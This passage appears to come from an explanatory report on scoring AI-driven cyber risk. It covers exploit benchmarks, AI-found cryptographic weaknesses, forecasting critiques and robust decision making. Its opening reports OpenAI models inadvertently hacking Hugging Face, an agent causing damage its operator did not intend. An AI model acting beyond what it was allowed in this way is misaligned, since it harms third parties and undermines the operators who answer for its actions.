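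The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The firm's entry wouldn't have covered this incident, even with a likelihood of 5, because no low-skilled criminal was involved. The incident belongs under a separate risk, that an AI agent causes damage its operator didn't intend.

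A month later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Many signatories know the models well, but some also sell AI or security products, and the letter is a prediction rather than a count of attacks.

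The models kept improving. On a benchmark of complete attack scenarios reported by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time and its June successor, Claude Mythos 5, 36.7%. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, the highest level in its 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

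A firm rescoring its register in late 2026 therefore has much better evidence about what models can do than about what attackers have done with them. It could reasonably raise the rating for obtaining exploits to 4 or 5 and raise the rating for a costly break-in by less. Many registers have only one entry for both, so raising the rating for exploits raises the rating for a break-in by the same amount.

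### Weaknesses in cryptography

A second capability appeared in the autumn, with even less public warning. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to discover that some cryptographic methods in use on the internet are weaker than people had thought. These weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

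Milder results had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. A firm that read this in the summer could have given "AI breaks our encryption" a likelihood of 1, much as it could have done with exploits in March. Within about four months, the US government was warning about cryptography already in use.

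Velocity is hard even to define for this risk. Suppose a spy agency copies a company's encrypted messages and later learns to read them. The company may not feel any effect for years, which is a 1 on COSO's scale, although the agency took the messages on the first day. If a weakness let an attacker forge the digital signature on a software update, the damage could start at once, which is a 5. It isn't clear from the public statements which of these attacks the weaknesses would allow.

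#### The response

The companies told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December, the NSA, which is responsible for the most sensitive US government networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for these methods. The NSA wants operators to start by listing where they depend on the older methods.

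The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies jointly said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

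Britain responded more calmly. Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines aren't optional.

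The two timetables imply different guesses about the diffusion lag. If, for example, hostile states can use the weaknesses by the end of 2028, Anthropic and OpenAI will have finished about 18 months earlier, while an organisation that waits for the British deadline will be two years late. Some equipment has a long response time whatever the deadline. The NSA warns that cryptography built into hardware can be difficult or impossible to update. Switching later also won't protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can.

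Unlike in April, defenders already had replacement methods, because they had been preparing for quantum computers for years. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of UK internet traffic uses these methods. A forecast about quantum computers prompted that work, which a likelihood rating for an AI discovery would have given defenders no reason to start.

The government may now restrict the research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work on cryptography, and that new rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. These restrictions might slow the spread of dangerous methods. But Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they note that laboratories outside the United States do this research too. If a foreign laboratory finds the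 next weakness first, defenders may get no warning before an attacker uses it.

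## Are the estimates good enough to replace scores?

In January 2026, nobody had the records to calculate the chance that an AI model would find weaknesses in widely used cryptography that year. A firm that entered "2%" in a quantitative register would have been guessing, and so would a firm that gave the risk a likelihood score of 1. Critics of probability estimates think the 2% is more misleading because it looks like a measurement.

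### The objection to probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines how a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know from theory how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of a huge one. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory.

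A forecaster's good track record also doesn't show that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million disaster a 1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

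Estimates of extinction risk also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the tournament lasted months and paid participants for persuading others.

Researchers who study decisions call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, how it works or how likely each outcome is. They object to using a single best estimate in these situations because a plan designed around it can fail badly if the estimate is wrong.

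A single probability also doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. The visible sides are one star and two blanks. Only one side definitely has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone might reasonably estimate the probability as 1/3, but that number doesn't show that half the die is hidden.

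Our firm's forecast has the same problem. It gave a 50% chance that criminals would have the dangerous capability by the last quarter. Lohn would split the forecast into certainty that they will, certainty that they won't, and ignorance. Both [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] correspond to 50%, but in the second case the firm knows almost nothing and has more to gain from looking for evidence.

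These critics worry mainly about extinction and other unprecedented catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions, but object to governments using them to justify costly restrictions. Lohn considers cyber intrusions common enough to analyze statistically. The objection therefore applies only partly to the firm's 12% chance of a break-in, because past break-ins provide evidence about frequency and costs, but not about how much a model released last month will change them.

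### Where the cyber estimates came from

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change their ransomware model, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds. The process takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used a human panel for this scenario only.

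The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average, as an expert who took the others' disagreement seriously should. The correlations, one per expert, averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this well and others hardly at all. The correlations don't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor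 at all five capability levels. The simulation draws on every expert equally often, so careless answers count as much as careful ones.

The specialists that Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, but quantities up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, the estimated harm is 91% lower, even if the probabilities match at every stage of the attack.

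The simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the humans did, possibly because the five roles were too similar. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, although they were told it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert reviewed their figures for implausible values. Nobody can say whether the human or simulated estimates were more accurate, because no data connect benchmark scores to real attacks.

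A larger panel would make the median more stable, but no easier to check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a yearly risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. Even ten years without such an epidemic would barely help us choose between these figures, because the chance of that is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. Cyberattacks are far more frequent, so people can check forecasts of ordinary attacks much sooner.

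### What two benchmarks can't register

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model grade the answers. The two they kept, Cybench and BountyBench, have 40 tasks each. Neither tests how well a model can trick people, although phishing is one of the nine scenarios. SaferAI's researchers call the reliance on two benchmarks a main limitation. Some experts also told them that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack stage they were estimating.

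Benchmarks also can't measure further improvement once a model solves every task. The input to SaferAI's network is the hardest task a model can solve, so its ransomware estimate can't rise above about $590 million a year, using the most likely values, however capable the model is. If Opus 4.6 had already saturated both benchmarks, the network would have given the same estimate for Mythos Preview, even though the number of Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181.

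AI models can reach the top of a benchmark quickly. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. SaferAI could add harder tasks, but experts would then have to estimate what solving them means for each factor. That could take months, and open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A likelihood rating can't go above 5 either, but a firm can redraw its scale in an afternoon.

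The score can also be too low because the tester stopped too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 keep solving more tasks when they can process more tokens (small pieces of text). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Two testers who set different limits could therefore enter different capability levels for the same model and get different estimates of harm.

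The field has no agreed way to settle such differences. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend networks, or for tracking how those abilities change. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that researchers don't yet know how to combine capability tests, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one risk estimate, and have done little work on when expert elicitation is reliable enough for AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numbers can give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide up resources, which are the main uses of a risk register. Three SaferAI researchers contributed to the paper, so the method's own developers accept much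 of this criticism.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of harm. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines some of them with results from Epoch AI's article on a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
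|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July |
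| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Most of the large errors were in the same direction. The forecast for Cybench, the only benchmark here used in SaferAI's models, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

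A firm can't correct for this by assuming that AI will move faster than any forecast, because some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to 75%.

#### Training and feedback

When calibrated forecasters give events a 20% chance, about 20% of those events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that training people to combine different kinds of information and avoid common biases has improved forecasts in fields such as geopolitics. But they argue that no amount of training helps when there is little useful evidence.

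Results for AI partly support them. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, yet Todd found that they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. However, knowing the subject doesn't always help. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate overall.

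Feedback may help more. Todd had expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace, and had misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Todd corrected both mistakes in 2025 and then made better forecasts, though this is one person's account. Our firm could give its security staff similar practice by asking them each quarter how many attempted break-ins they expect, then comparing their answers with the actual number. That wouldn't show whether their estimates of rare disasters are any good.

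AI forecasters could make the process cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far on one leading test favour short-term topics with plenty of data, but it sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison.

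Risk models mostly rely on answers to conditional questions, such as how often an attack would succeed if criminals had a certain model. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI progress is also an exception to their good forecasting record. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

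### When a wide interval is enough

Defenders of quantitative models reply that a matrix relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people track who predicts well. Numbers are therefore easier to check, but a firm also needs to know whether numbers this uncertain can help it make decisions.

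Suppose our firm's 12% estimate for the yearly probability of a break-in could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. New remote-access software would prevent three quarters of break-ins, which cost $5.9 million each on average. The software's yearly saving is therefore 0.75 × $5.9 million × the yearly probability of a break-in.

| Probability of a break-in | Yearly saving | Worth buying at $100,000 a year? | Worth buying at $400,000 a year? |
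|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $133,000 | Yes | No |
| 12% | $531,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | $1.33m | Yes | Yes |

At $100,000, the firm should buy the software if the true value is anywhere in the interval, so it doesn't need to debate the 12% estimate. But the ends of the interval are also guesses. Buying stops being worthwhile below 2.3%, which is close enough to the lower end of 3% to worry a firm whose past intervals were too narrow.

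At $400,000, the decision changes at a probability of about 9%. The interval doesn't settle the decision, but it narrows the question to whether the probability is above or below 9%. If the firm thinks 3% and 30% are equally likely, finding out which is right before buying would be worth about $134,000 on average. It could spend some of that on testing a new model against a copy of its network.

On COSO's frequency scale, 3% a year rates 3 and 30% a year rates 4. With an impact of 4, the scores are 12 and 16. Both are high on Lancaster's bands, so anyone following the matrix would act across the whole interval, whatever the software costs. The boundary between a 3 and a 4 is once in 25 years, or 4% a year, which is unrelated to the 9% at which this decision changes.

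The interval is less useful for ranking. The expected loss from break-ins could be from $177,000 to $1.77 million a year, and the firm's estimate for the customer data leak is $430,000, so the firm can't tell which is larger. The matrix ranks break-ins first, with a score of 12 or 16 against 10 for the leak, but only because it leaves out the uncertainty.

A regulator would face the same problem with SaferAI's ransomware estimate for the AI of October 2025, which runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. If the regulator's limit were $5 million, the whole range would be over it, and the human experts' higher figures would strengthen that conclusion. If the limit were $500 million, it would fall inside the range, and the regulator couldn't tell from the estimate whether the risk was acceptable.

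### Choosing without a probability

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for deeply uncertain situations. The analyst lists possible actions, works out how each would perform in many different scenarios, and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them. The analyst doesn't have to assign probabilities to the scenarios. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse an action does in a scenario than the best action for that scenario.

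Suppose the firm can afford only one project this year. The new software costs $400,000. For $100,000, the firm could instead set up offline backups and a tested way to disconnect its network, which would halve the loss from each break-in. The table shows each project's cost plus the expected loss that remains.

| Action | If the probability is 3% | If it is 12% | If it is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
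| Do nothing | $177,000 | $708,000 | $1.77m | $927,000 |
| Replace the software | $444,000 | $577,000 | $843,000 | $267,000 |
| Backups and disconnection | $189,000 | $454,000 | $985,000 | $142,000 |

Backups are cheapest only in the middle scenario, but in the others they cost at most $142,000 more than the cheapest option. A manager who estimates 3% and one who estimates 30% could both accept backups without settling their disagreement.

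The analyst then looks for conditions in which the preferred action fails. Backups don't help much if the gang copies customer data and threatens to publish it. If backups reduced the average loss by only 20%, choosing them would leave the firm about $673,000 worse off than the best option in the worst scenario. The firm could plan for this by starting with backups and replacing the software as soon as an open-weight model passes a chosen hacking test, provided the test gives at least four months' warning.

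Choosing the scenarios still requires some judgement about likelihood, because leaving one out means treating it as too unlikely to matter. If the firm added a scenario with a 60% chance of a break-in, the largest regret for backups would rise to $585,000, and replacing the software would become the more robust choice.

The method also takes more work than scoring, and it compares actions instead of ranking risks. The table shows that backups are a sensible response to break-ins, but not whether break-ins matter more than the data leak or the severed cable. To compare projects that address different risks, the firm would first need to design them and estimate their effects in every scenario. With 60 entries in its register, it would still need a quicker way to choose which to analyse.
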